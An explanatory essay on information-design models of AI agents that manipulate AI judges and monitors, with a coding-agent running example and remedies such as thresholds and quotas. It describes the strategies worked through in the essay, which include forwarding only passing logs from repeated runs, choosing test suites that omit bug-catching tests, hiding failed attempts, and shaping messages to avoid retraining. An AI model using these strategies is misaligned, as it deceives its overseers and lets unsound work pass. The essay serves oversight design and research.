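# Information design models of agents that manipulate AI judges and monitors

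## When an AI judge depends on evidence from an interested party

Information design is a branch of economic theory that studies how one party's choice of what to reveal changes what another party decides. It grew out of work on cheap talk and disclosure, and economists have mostly applied it to people, such as a salesman facing a buyer or a manager facing the stock market. The same mathematics applies to AI systems, because it requires only that one party knows something, another makes a decision, and their aims differ.

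An AI judge is a model that reads a piece of work, such as an answer or a change to a program, and accepts it, rejects it or scores it. A monitor is a judge that watches another agent's actions and can approve, restrict or reward them. Developers use both because AI agents produce more work than people can review. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also mentions safety proposals in which independent models monitor one another, and suggests that an AI trusted to be honest might supervise or design other models.

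Much of what a judge reads comes from the agent under assessment. After hours in a codebase, a coding agent has information that the judge may lack, such as which tests it ran, which it skipped and which failures it attributed to chance. The judge gets the edited files, a summary the agent wrote and perhaps a log the agent picked. The judge could in principle redo all the work, but that would remove most of the reason for using the agent.

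### The running example

Suppose a coding agent submits changes to a program, and 30% of them are sound. The agent is the sender, because it knows more than the judge and chooses what evidence to present. Economists call the judge the receiver. The state is the fact that matters for the decision but that the judge does not observe, in this case whether a given change is sound. The judge's prior is the probability it assigns to the change being sound before it sees any evidence, which is 0.3.

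Payoffs are numbers that rank outcomes for each party. The judge gets +1 for accepting a sound change, −1 for accepting an unsound one, and 0 for rejecting. The agent gets 1 whenever the judge accepts and 0 otherwise. Saying that the agent "wants" acceptance means only that training has led it to choose whatever tends to get changes accepted.

If the judge thinks a change is sound with probability p, its expected payoff from accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. At the prior of 0.3, this payoff is −0.4, so a judge with no other evidence rejects everything, and both parties get 0. A judge that could see whether each change was sound would accept only the sound 30%, and both parties would get 0.3 on average. The sender's advantage is the agent's expected payoff minus what it would get if the judge decided on the prior alone. Since the agent would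 get zero in that case, its advantage here equals the share of changes the judge accepts.

Evidence moves the judge from its prior to a posterior, the probability it holds afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is its prior probability times the chance of seeing the evidence in that state, divided by the sum of these products over all states. Suppose a test passes 90% of sound changes and 20% of unsound ones, and the judge runs it once. The probability that a change is sound and passes is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it is unsound and passes is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After a pass, the posterior probability that the change is sound is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, so the judge accepts it.

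If the agent instead runs the test itself, up to five times, and forwards only a passing log, nearly every sound change yields at least one pass, but so do 67% of the unsound ones (assuming the runs are independent). The posterior probability that the change is sound after a pass drops to about 0.39, so the judge should reject. A judge that treats the log as the result of a single run accepts anyway and loses about 0.17 per submission, even though every log it sees is genuine.

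### Choosing a model

How informative a message is depends on the rules under which the sender chose it, and economists have three main families of models for those rules. In cheap talk, messages do not directly affect anyone's payoff, and nobody can check them. In models of verifiable evidence, also called disclosure models, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a signaling scheme before it learns the state. The scheme is a rule, known to the judge, that sets the probability of each message in each state. The sender picks the scheme with the highest expected payoff for itself, given that the judge will update by Bayes' rule and then act in its own interest.

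Commitment means fixing a rule in advance and keeping to it even when breaking it would be advantageous. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, sorts the models by who can commit and by whether the available messages depend on the state. Someone building a judge can similarly ask whether either side can commit to a rule and whether the judge can check what the agent shows.

| Model | What the judge can check | Who commits | Example |
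|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Nothing | Nobody | A written assurance that the change is safe |
| Verifiable evidence | Whatever the agent shows | Nobody | A test log that the judge can reproduce |
| Bayesian persuasion | The sender's reporting rule | The sender | A test plan that the agent fixes before writing any code |

A judge can also commit to an acceptance rule, for instance when a developer hard-codes it. The problem is then one of mechanism design, which studies rules fixed in advance that tie permissions or rewards to what agents report and do. Real submissions often mix the types. For example, a pull request may contain both a reproducible log and three paragraphs of assurance, and the judge should treat the two differently.

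### Why a bare assurance carries no weight

Suppose the agent can only assert that its change is sound. In equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its own strategy, and the judge's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. If one message led to a higher acceptance rate than the others, agents with unsound changes would send it too, since sending it carries no penalty and they want acceptance just as much. So every message in use must have the same acceptance rate. The judge's posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so after at least one message the posterior is 0.3 or lower and the judge rejects. The acceptance rate for that message is zero, so it is zero for all of them.

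The argument holds for any set of messages, so a longer questionnaire doesn't help if the agent can fill in every box at will. But it does depend on the agent being indifferent to lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as "two extremes in a continuum". An agent would be at the verifiable disclosure extreme if training had made it want to avoid giving a false assurance more than it wanted to be accepted. The judge could then take its word as proof, but would first have to know this about the agent, and the agent's own statement on the matter is more cheap talk.

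*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align, so they want similar but not identical actions. In this model, the sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in.

Suppose the judge decides what share of users, from 0 to 1, should receive a new version of a program. The state θ is the right share, and the judge considers every value equally likely. If the judge chooses a, it loses (θ − a)². The agent prefers a slightly wider release and loses (θ + 0.1 − a)², so its bias, the distance between its preferred action and the judge's, is 0.1. Exactly honest reporting can't last, because if the judge believed every number the agent reported, the agent would add 0.1 to each.

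A coarser report can be honest. Say the agent reports "low" when θ is below some cut c and "high" when it is above. The judge answers each report with the middle of its interval, c/2 or (1 + c)/2. For the agent to report truthfully on both sides of the cut, it must be indifferent exactly at the cut, where its favourite action is c + 0.1. That point must lie halfway between the judge's two answers:

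c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 0.3.

The judge therefore releases to 15% of users after "low" and to 65% after "high". At the cut, the agent would like a release to 40% of users, which is 25 points from either outcome, so it is indifferent between the two answers. It prefers the outcome of "low" below the cut and the outcome of "high" above it, so it has no reason to lie.

The judge's expected loss falls from 0.083 with no report to 0.031 with the two-word report. The agent's expected loss is always 0.01 (the square of the bias) higher than the judge's, so it falls by the same amount. If the agent could make the judge believe it completely, its expected loss would fall further, from 0.041 to 0.01.

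No finer honest report is possible at this bias. In the uniform case, Wolitzky derives a recurrence in which each interval is wider than the one before by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Intervals of 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1, but three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.2. A third interval becomes possible only when the bias is below 1/12, and at a bias of 1/4 or more the agent can convey no information. Uninformative talk is always an equilibrium, because a judge that ignores reports gives the agent no reason to make them meaningful.

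A designer who asks this agent for a confidence score to two decimal places will get only about one bit of information. An exception can arise when the states themselves come in steps. If the right share could only be 0, 25, 50 or 75%, overclaiming by one step would leave the agent 15 points from its favourite action instead of 10, so it would do better to report honestly. Wolitzky's example has the same four states but a larger bias of 3/16, and an agent in the lowest state gains by claiming the next one up. Limiting the agent to four answers when the states are finer would not make honesty its best choice, because it still knows the exact state and shifts the boundaries between the answers.

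The two sides' interests can also align on a second dimension, such as which of two options is better. Wolitzky describes a result of the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh about a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which good is better because it earns the same from selling either. In the coding example, the agent could submit two independent attempts at one task, each sound with probability 0.3, and recommend one. If it recommends a sound attempt whenever there is one, the recommended attempt is sound with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and the judge accepts.

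However, the agent's acceptance rate rises from 0 to 100%, while the judge's payoff rises only from 0 to 0.02. With three attempts, the probability is 0.66 and the judge's payoff is 0.31. Wolitzky also doubts that equilibria of this type are robust, because the agent is exactly indifferent about which attempt it recommends. If it has even a slight preference, say for the attempt with less code, that will probably determine its recommendation.

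### When silence becomes suspicious

The judge's position changes a good deal when the agent can withhold evidence but not forge it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. In every sequential equilibrium (one in which the buyer must respond sensibly to any report, expected or not), the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had already given essentially the same argument.

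Economists call the process unraveling. Suppose changes come in five quality grades, 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the judge's rating equals the average grade it expects. The agent wants a high rating and can either prove its grade or stay silent. If every agent stayed silent, the rating would be 3, so agents with grades 4 and 5 would disclose their evidence. The silent agents would then have grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so agents with grade 3 would disclose too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so agents with grade 2 would also disclose. Only agents with grade 1 gain nothing by disclosing, so the judge can infer that a silent agent has grade 1. Milgrom calls the judge's attitude "extreme skepticism".

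The running example has only one step. If the agent can document every sound change, a change without documents must be unsound. The judge accepts the documented 30%, rejects the rest and earns 0.3, as much as if it could see the state directly.

Much of this depends on two assumptions. One is that the agent always gains when the judge thinks better of its change. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, shows how this can fail when the judge can only accept or reject. If the share of sound changes rises to 60%, a judge with no other information accepts everything and earns 0.2. An agent that could prove its change is sound has no reason to do so, because the change will be accepted anyway, and its silence allows unsound changes to pass too. In another equilibrium, agents prove their sound changes, and the judge rejects the rest and earns 0.6. A developer can push towards that equilibrium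 by making rejection the default for undocumented work. Once agents respond to the default, it needs no enforcement, because silence then does indicate an unsound change.

The other assumption is that the judge can tell when the agent is holding something back. Milgrom says explicitly that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which AI judges can seldom do.

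### When the agent cannot prove that it has nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In his model, as Lipman presents it, the sender has perfect evidence with some probability and otherwise has none, and a sender without evidence cannot prove that it has none. The sender therefore shows good evidence and withholds bad evidence, since it can pass for a sender with no evidence. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a common theme of later work is that unraveling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

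Suppose the coding agent can document only half of its sound changes. The others are just as good, but testing them requires hardware the agent cannot access. Out of 100 submissions, 15 arrive with proof and 85 without, and only 15 of those 85 are sound. The judge's posterior probability that an undocumented change is sound is therefore 15/85, or about 0.18. The judge rejects all 85, including the 15 sound ones. The judge's payoff and the agent's both drop from 0.3 to 0.15.

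The same uncertainty can also lead the judge to accept bad changes. If 70% of submissions were sound and the agent could still document only half of those, the probability that an undocumented submission was sound would be 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. The judge would then accept everything, including the unsound changes, because it could not distinguish them from sound changes that lacked documentation.

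A more forgiving rule would not help in the original example. If the judge accepts undocumented changes some fraction of the time, it gains 0.15 times that fraction from sound changes and loses 0.70 times that fraction from unsound ones, so the best fraction is zero. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Evidence Games*. In their games, the agent always prefers a higher reward, whatever its evidence, and can reveal all or only part of that evidence. The judge wants the reward to match the agent's true worth. If the agent leans slightly towards telling the whole truth, a judge that commits to a reward policy in advance gets the same outcome as one that responds to the evidence it sees.

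In their example, a professor negotiates salary with a dean. With probability one half the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. Otherwise the professor is equally likely to have good evidence (worth 90) or bad evidence (worth 30). Professors with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays 50, the average worth of everyone who shows nothing. This underpays professors who have no evidence by 10 on average and overpays those with bad evidence by 20. Still, the dean cannot do better by promising leniency, since professors would reveal bad evidence only if it earned them more than showing none. Hart and colleagues apply the result to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences. An AI judge instructed never to hold missing evidence against an agent likewise loses the information that silence carries.

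The judge does better when sound work is easier to document. In the running example, its payoff is 0.3 times the share of sound changes that are documented, so raising that share from 50% to 90% raises the payoff from 0.15 to 0.27. The judge could also spend resources inspecting some of the cases where the agent offers no evidence.

Documentation usually has some cost, rather than being free or impossible. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) covers all these cases in one model, in which the sender privately knows its cost of disclosing. A cost that is either zero or infinite reproduces Dye's model, and a single fixed cost reproduces another classic one. A coding judge faces the same problem whether the agent cannot document half of its sound changes or would find documenting them more costly than acceptance is worth, but a larger computing budget for tests can help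 in the second case. The model also fits a sample of earnings forecasts in which managers disclosed a good deal of bad news, which classical models without random costs rule out. This evidence is about managers, and language models may not have a similar spread of costs.

Whether a sender discloses evidence can depend on the evidence's age as well as the cost of disclosure. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the sender has an exact observation of something that keeps changing, and only the sender knows how old the observation is. Senders with fresh observations pay to certify them, while those with sufficiently stale ones all stay silent. Any positive certification cost rules out full disclosure. A test log from before the last ten edits is an example of stale evidence.

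Judges also have limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can examine only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything missing is no better than the worst item shown. How much the buyer learns can depend on convention, as Lipman explains with a model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty. Suppose a change faces three checks, each equally likely to pass or fail, and the judge can look at one result, which the agent selects. If the agent shows a passing check chosen at random, the judge learns only that at least one passed, and expects an average of 1.71 passes. If both sides instead expect the agent to show the first passing check in a fixed order, the judge expects an average of 2 passes when shown the first check, 1.5 when shown the second and 1 when shown the third. The agent then does best to show the earliest pass it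 has, and the judge learns more from one result than when the agent chooses at random.

Selective disclosure can also affect the work itself. Lipman reports a result from joint research with Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel on a manager who chooses a project before any evidence about it exists. One project is worth 4 for certain. The other is worth 6 or 0 with equal chances, averaging 3. If observers expect the safe project, they value a silent manager's project at 4. A manager who cares only about that immediate valuation then gains by choosing the risky project, because he can show proof of a 6 and hide proof of a 0. In equilibrium, the loss can reach half the value of the best available project (the first best), but no more except in a degenerate case. A coding agent that can hide its failed attempts has the same reason to prefer risky changes over reliable ones.

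### The question AISI put to researchers

In August 2025, AISI's Alignment Project listed problems of this type among the research it wanted to fund. The forum version of *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes the project as a global fund of over £15 million, backed by governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropy. The text starts from the premise that current frontier models already behave sycophantically and deceptively, which it treats as arguably evidence of strategic behaviour.

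Starting from Bayesian persuasion, AISI asks whether people who know that a misaligned AI is trying to deceive them can design mechanisms that make it optimal for the AI to send more information. It suggests limiting the form of the message as one possibility. The older models give mixed results for this approach. Restricting the form can't make a bare assurance informative, because the argument against it holds for every possible set of messages. But requiring checks to be shown in a fixed order does extract more information from an agent that can't forge results.

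AISI also asks how sensitive the persuasion model is to its assumptions, and names bounded rationality, errors and multiple dimensions. A related question in the same agenda points to a difference from most of the economic literature, which is that developers can change an AI sender's payoffs through training in response to its past behaviour. Unlike the salesman and the professor, an agent that knows this may choose its messages partly to avoid being changed.

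## Calculating what a sender can gain by choosing evidence

The coding agent can gain the most when it commits to its reporting rule, as in Bayesian persuasion. This is true even though a committed sender, unlike one that discloses selectively, can't hide a bad result afterwards.

### The agent's best scheme

Suppose the agent picks a test suite that every sound change passes and that a share x of the unsound changes also pass. Then 30% of all submissions are sound and pass, and a share 0.7x are unsound and pass. After a pass, the posterior probability that the change is sound is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x). The judge accepts if this is at least one half, which requires 0.7x ≤ 0.3. The agent wants as many accepted passes as possible, so it chooses x = 3/7.

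Out of 100 submissions, 30 sound changes and 30 unsound ones pass, and the judge accepts all 60. The sender's advantage is therefore 0.6, twice what it would be if the judge could see the state. The judge gains 30 points on the sound changes and loses 30 on the unsound ones, so its payoff is zero, the same as if it had rejected everything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers in an example where a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the full outcome. The court convicts 60% of defendants even though it knows that 70% are innocent.

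At a posterior of exactly one half, the judge is indifferent, and the model assumes that it accepts. This assumption matters little because with a suite that passes 42% of unsound changes, the judge strictly prefers to accept, and the agent still gets 59.4% of its changes through. The agent can do this without forging or hiding anything if it can influence which tests count, for instance by leaving out those that would catch a certain kind of bug.

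The same method works for larger problems. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender loses nothing by using only messages that recommend an action, as long as each recommendation satisfies a condition called obedience. Obedience means that, given the recommendation, the recommended action has at least as high an expected payoff for the judge as any other action. For "accept" in the running example, the condition is 0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0.

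Bayes plausibility means that the judge's posteriors must average to its prior. Here, the judge's posterior is 0.5 after 60% of submissions and 0 after the other 40%, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior. Bayes' rule imposes no other limit, because some scheme can produce any set of posteriors with the right average.

The sender's problem has a geometric solution called concavification. The agent's payoff, plotted against the judge's posterior, is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards. If a scheme leads to two posteriors, the agent's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two matching points on this curve. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3, and no other line does better. The highest payoffs available at each prior form the concave closure, the lowest concave curve that never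 falls below the original one. Here it equals 2p for a prior p up to one half, and 1 after that. The sender's advantage is the gap between the two curves at the prior. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses this gap as the benchmark for what a language model could gain as a sender.

The sender does best with full disclosure if the payoff curve is convex (bending upwards), and with silence if it is concave. Suppose the judge gives a score equal to its posterior, and training rewards the agent with the square of that score. If the agent stays silent, the score is 0.3 and the reward is 0.3² = 0.09. With full disclosure, the agent earns 1 on 30% of submissions and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.3. If the reward is instead the square root of the score, the agent earns about 0.55 by staying silent and still averages 0.3 with full disclosure. A pass mark at one half gives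 a curve that is neither convex nor concave, and the agent does best by revealing only part of the information it could reveal.

In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2022) asked whether this result could help people learn from persuasive AI. Charlie Steiner replied that he doubted it would help much, because he expected convex rewards to be useful either only in simple, low-impact domains or only if the designer already knew which beliefs people should end up with.

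Two features of the example hold quite generally. When the judge takes the action the sender likes least, it is certain that this action is right. When it takes an action the sender prefers, it is nearly always indifferent between that action and another. A developer can look for this pattern in a judge's record. If the rejected changes are all bad and the accepted ones only just meet the standard, the agent may be choosing its tests to suit the judge, although an honest agent with a lot of borderline work could produce a similar record.

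### When the judge can do worse than its prior

A Bayesian judge that knows the sender's scheme does at least as well on average by reading the evidence as by ignoring it. If it ignored the message, it would take the action that is best under the prior. After reading the message, it takes the action that is best under the posterior, which has an expected payoff at least as high given that message. Since this is true for every message, it is also true on average. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares ignoring the sender to walking away from a negotiation.

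This floor applies only on average, so individual decisions can still go wrong. Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017), in *Resisting Persuasion*, point out that persuasion changes the type of mistakes without increasing their number. In the running example, a judge without evidence wrongly rejects sound changes in 30% of cases. With the agent's test suite, it instead wrongly accepts unsound changes in 30% of cases.

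If the judge's payoffs understate the harm from those errors, the floor no longer protects the developer. Suppose accepting an unsound change does 3 units of harm, instead of the 1 assumed in the judge's payoffs. The same 60 acceptances then give the developer 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 per submission, whereas rejecting everything would give 0.

The judge also needs the right prior. If only 20% of changes are sound but the judge still assumes 30%, it will keep accepting every change that passes the suite, and its payoff falls to 0.2 − 0.8 × 3/7, or about −0.14. It also has to know how the sender produced the evidence. The judge that mistook the best of five test runs for a single run lost about 0.17 per submission.

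The floor also assumes that the quality of the work is fixed. If agents become careless because they expect the judge to accept more, the prior may get worse even though the judge still does no worse than the prior. The proof also assumes that the judge updates by Bayes' rule, and a judge that responds to wording may not. Steiner raised the same doubt about AI senders.

### Letting the judge commit first

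A more lenient judge gets worse evidence from the agent. Suppose the judge loses only 0.5 by accepting an unsound change, so it accepts whenever its posterior that the change is sound exceeds one third. The agent can then choose a laxer suite and get 90% of its changes accepted, and two thirds of those accepted changes are unsound. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication.

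A judge can use the same effect in its own favour by committing to be stricter than it would like to be. Suppose the developer hard-codes a rule that accepts a change only if the posterior is at least t. The agent still passes all sound changes, and it adds unsound ones until the posterior after a pass is exactly t. The judge then accepts a share 0.3/t of submissions and earns 2t − 1 on each, so its payoff is

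(0.3/t) × (2t − 1) = 0.6 − 0.3/t.

With t = 0.5, the judge's payoff is zero. With t = 0.9, the judge accepts a third of submitted changes, nine tenths of which are sound, and its payoff is about 0.27, against a maximum of 0.3. The agent can get only about 5% of unsound ones accepted, and its payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

The rule must bind the judge. A judge that was free to choose would accept a change that is sound with probability 0.6, since accepting has an expected payoff of 0.2. An agent that foresees this has no reason to supply better evidence.

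Half of the agent's original gain therefore comes from moving first. It gets 0.6 when it fixes its scheme before the judge responds, and 0.3 when a judge that demands conclusive evidence fixes its rule first. Lin and colleagues distinguish this first-proposer advantage from the sender's informational advantage. They also had language models compute outcomes of repeated persuasion games in which a proposer could get at most 0.67. With OpenAI's o3, the final proposer got 0.66 on average when the same side always proposed, and 0.49 when the sides took turns. Each setting had only 12 runs, and the prompts told the models to be rational and self-interested, so this is mainly a check of the theory.

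A high threshold can leave the judge worse off if the agent can't produce evidence that strong. Suppose the best available suite passes every sound change and 10.7% of unsound ones, which makes the posterior after a pass 0.8. At a threshold of 0.9 the judge accepts nothing and earns 0, compared with 0.225 at a threshold of 0.8. Choosing 0.9 over 0.8 makes sense only if the developer is more than 84% sure that the stronger evidence exists (0.225/0.267).

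*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) studies this problem for a receiver that commits first to a rule for responding and may not know what the sender wants or what evidence it has. Under one such rule, "shoot-the-agent", the receiver demands the best test that exists and responds to anything else with the action the sender likes least. If the receiver knows which tests are possible, it does as well as it would if the sender chose the best test for it. But if it is wrong about which tests are possible, it punishes a sender that could not comply.

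Bergemann and colleagues recommend a quota, which fixes in advance how often the judge will take each action. For example, the judge might accept exactly 30% of submissions, choosing those with the best evidence. The agent can then no longer raise its acceptance rate with a laxer test suite, so even a slight preference for sound work will make it supply the most informative one. Bergemann and colleagues assume such a preference by setting the agent's payoff equal to the judge's payoff plus a term, possibly very large, that depends only on the judge's action. They suggest this could describe a generative AI agent whose training rewards depend on the style of its output.

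A quota has its own drawback, because the judge has to fill it even when the evidence is poor. Bergemann and colleagues rate each rule by its worst-case regret, which is the largest possible gap between what the judge earns and what it would have earned had it known the sender's preferences and evidence. By this measure, no rule beats the best quota. In the running example, if the agent may have no evidence, the best quota is about 22.5%, with a worst-case regret of 0.09. A judge that accepts whenever the posterior is above one half can have a regret of 0.3. A developer who uses a quota should also limit the number of submissions, since an agent could otherwise add junk submissions to get more changes accepted.

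Tsakas and colleagues consider a receiver that makes acceptance costly for itself. For instance, a coding judge might pay for a human sign-off from its own budget. A fixed cost of 0.8 raises the judge's threshold to 0.9 and improves the evidence, but the judge pays 0.8 on a third of submissions, which cancels the gain of 0.27. A random cost works better if the agent has to choose its evidence before anyone knows the cost. If the cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, full disclosure becomes optimal for the agent and the judge earns 0.15. With the best distribution of costs, the judge earns 0.225.

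A developer who can hard-code the judge's rule can avoid that drawback by making the threshold random. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. The suite that used to get 60% of changes accepted now gets 24%, while a conclusive suite gets 30%, so the agent prefers the conclusive one. If the best available suite reaches only 0.8, the agent does best by using it, and the judge still accepts some changes.

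The table gives the judge's payoff in the running example under each rule. The quota row assumes that the agent at least slightly prefers sound work.

| Rule fixed in advance | Conclusive evidence exists | Best evidence reaches 0.8 | No evidence exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Conclusive evidence only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
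| Quota of 30% | 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Random threshold | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0 |

The random threshold looks best when the developer is unsure about the evidence but knows that the agent wants acceptance. The quota protects against bias in any direction, including a bias toward having certain changes rejected.

The share of sound submissions is fixed at 30% in all these figures, but a standard also affects what people submit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) notes that looser standards of evidence for drug approval lead companies to run more trials of less promising drugs. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), a principal who can announce an approval standard in advance sets a higher one than she would otherwise apply, and only good candidates then find it worth making an effort. She gains more from committing to the standard than to the precision of the test, because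 with a low standard, a more precise test attracts even more bad candidates.

According to *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), loosening the threshold can also make a submission less likely to pass if the applicant's marginal costs rise faster than its expected revenue. So a developer who changes the threshold should then remeasure the share of sound submissions.

### How much a human can learn from a misaligned sender

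If the agent moves first, the judge in the running example gains nothing from the evidence. The judge might do better when one message covers several facts. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) calculate the most a human could gain from an AI that commits to the scheme that benefits it most.

In their model, the state is a string of n bits. For the coding agent, each bit could stand for one change in a batch, with 1 for sound and 0 for unsound. The AI sees the string and sends a message, and the human then guesses every bit. The human earns a point for each correct guess, and the AI earns a point for each bit the human guesses is 1, even if the guess is wrong.

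Let pᵢ be the prior probability that bit i is 1. With no message, the human guesses the more likely value of each bit and earns an expected R₀ = Σᵢ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) points, which is at least n/2. Let R be the human's expected points with a message, and let S be the AI's.

Consider one bit. If it is 1, the human and the AI both earn a point when the human guesses 1, and neither does otherwise. If it is 0, exactly one of them earns a point, whatever the guess. So together they earn at most 1 plus the value of the bit. Adding up all the bits gives the sender-receiver tradeoff,

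R + S ≤ n + P,

where P is the expected number of 1s in the string.

The AI's points also have a ceiling. The human guesses 1 for a bit only if its posterior is at least one half, which can happen with probability at most 2pᵢ, or 1 if 2pᵢ is larger than 1. In the running example, a prior of 0.3 allowed acceptance 60% of the time. The AI's ceiling is the sum of these limits, M, and algebra shows that R₀ = n + P − M. If the AI reaches its ceiling, the tradeoff therefore leaves the human with at most R₀, so the message has been of no use to the human.

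To get an upper bound on the human's gain, Yachbes and Tardos find a lower bound on what the AI can achieve, using what they call the OR scheme. The AI draws a second string from the prior, independently of the real one, and shows the human both without revealing which is real, so each is equally likely to be the real one. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the posterior probability that the real bit is 1 is either one half or 1, so the human guesses 1. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)² = 2pᵢ − pᵢ², which is at least halfway between pᵢ and the ceiling for that bit. The AI's best scheme must do at least as well, so S ≥ (M + P)/2.

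Putting this into the tradeoff gives R ≤ n − (M − P)/2. Since M − P equals n − R₀, it follows that

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2.

And because n is at most 2R₀, R can never exceed 3/2 of R₀.

The 3/2 caps the human's benefit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any benefit. If the bits are independent, the AI can treat each one like the single change in the running example and reach its ceiling, and the human gains nothing. If the bits are nearly independent, the possible gain is small. Suppose the prior gives every string at least 1 − η times the probability it would have if the bits were independent with the same individual probabilities. Then the human's payoff is at most (1 + 2η)R₀, which is 10% above R₀ when η is 0.05.

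Correlation can help the human because evidence about one bit is then also evidence about the others, so the AI can't adjust each posterior separately. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits and six possible strings. The third bit has a probability of 0.4 and the other five have 0.5, so R₀ is 3.1 and the AI's ceiling is 5.8. In the scheme below, each recommendation pools two strings in equal shares.

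| Recommended guess | Strings behind it | How often | AI's points | Human's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101, 100110 | 20% | 4 | 5 |
| 011111 | 001000, 010111 | 40% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 111011 | 100011, 111000 | 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 111111 | 010111, 111000 | 20% | 6 | 3.5 |

The AI averages 5 points and the human averages 3.9. The human's average is 39/31, or about 1.26, times R₀. Yachbes and Tardos prove that no obedient scheme gives the AI more than 5, so this scheme is optimal for the AI. The best possible constant for the cap therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, and they leave its exact value open.

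However, the AI could also earn 5 points by staying silent. The human would then guess 1 on the five even bits (again assuming the human breaks ties in the AI's favor) and 0 on the third, and would earn only 3.1. The ratio of 39/31 is the human's best case among schemes that are equally good for the AI, and an AI that cares only about 1s has no reason to choose the scheme that produces it.

A developer shouldn't count on correlated submissions to make a misaligned agent informative. The developer does better by moving first, because the 3/2 cap doesn't apply in that case. A human who could require conclusive evidence for every bit would earn n, which can be up to twice R₀.

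The model also assumes that the AI knows the whole string and that the human values each correct guess separately. Yachbes and Tardos suggest studying cases where the AI has only partial information and cases with several senders.

### Whether an AI agent can commit

These calculations assume that the agent can commit to a reporting rule. That is a strong assumption, but the result is useful even if the agent can't commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing a Bayesian receiver can't gain more in any other communication game than it does with commitment. A developer can therefore treat 0.6 as the worst case for the running example, provided that the judge meets the conditions for the floor.

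How close an agent gets to that figure depends on what takes the place of commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a school, which may know every student's ability before it assigns grades, as long as employers know its grading policy. A language model with frozen weights is similar in some ways. It produces each message with a fixed probability for a given input, and a developer with a large record of checked submissions can estimate how often it recommends unsound changes.

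But frozen weights fix how the model responds to its entire input, which includes much more than whether the change is sound. An agent might rarely recommend unsound changes in small codebases but often recommend them in large ones. A judge therefore can't infer the scheme for a particular case from the average rate alone.

The order of training also matters. If a developer trains an agent against a judge with a fixed threshold, the judge has in effect moved first. It keeps that advantage only if its posteriors reflect the current agent's behaviour. Otherwise, training may find messages that were good evidence only when earlier agents sent them. If the developer recalibrates the judge after every round and lets it accept whenever accepting has the higher expected payoff, training can push the agent towards the 3/7 scheme.

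A developer can often see only how many changes the agent recommends. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask which schemes a sender would stick to if it could secretly change its rule as long as the overall frequency of each message stayed the same. In their example, 30% of a used-car seller's cars are good, and the seller promises to pass all of those and 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers see that 60% of cars pass. If an unsold good car is worth more to the seller than an unsold bad one, the seller gains by failing all the good cars and passing bad ones in their place, which keeps the pass rate at 60%. Buyers foresee this, so no car sells.

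If the seller's payoff doesn't depend on quality, the seller gains nothing from the swap, and Lin and Liu show that every scheme is credible. This case fits an agent that only wants acceptance, although that agent doesn't lose from the swap either. An agent that specifically wants unsound changes accepted is like the car seller. With such an agent, the judge learns nothing from a stable approval rate and needs to check a sample of individual changes.

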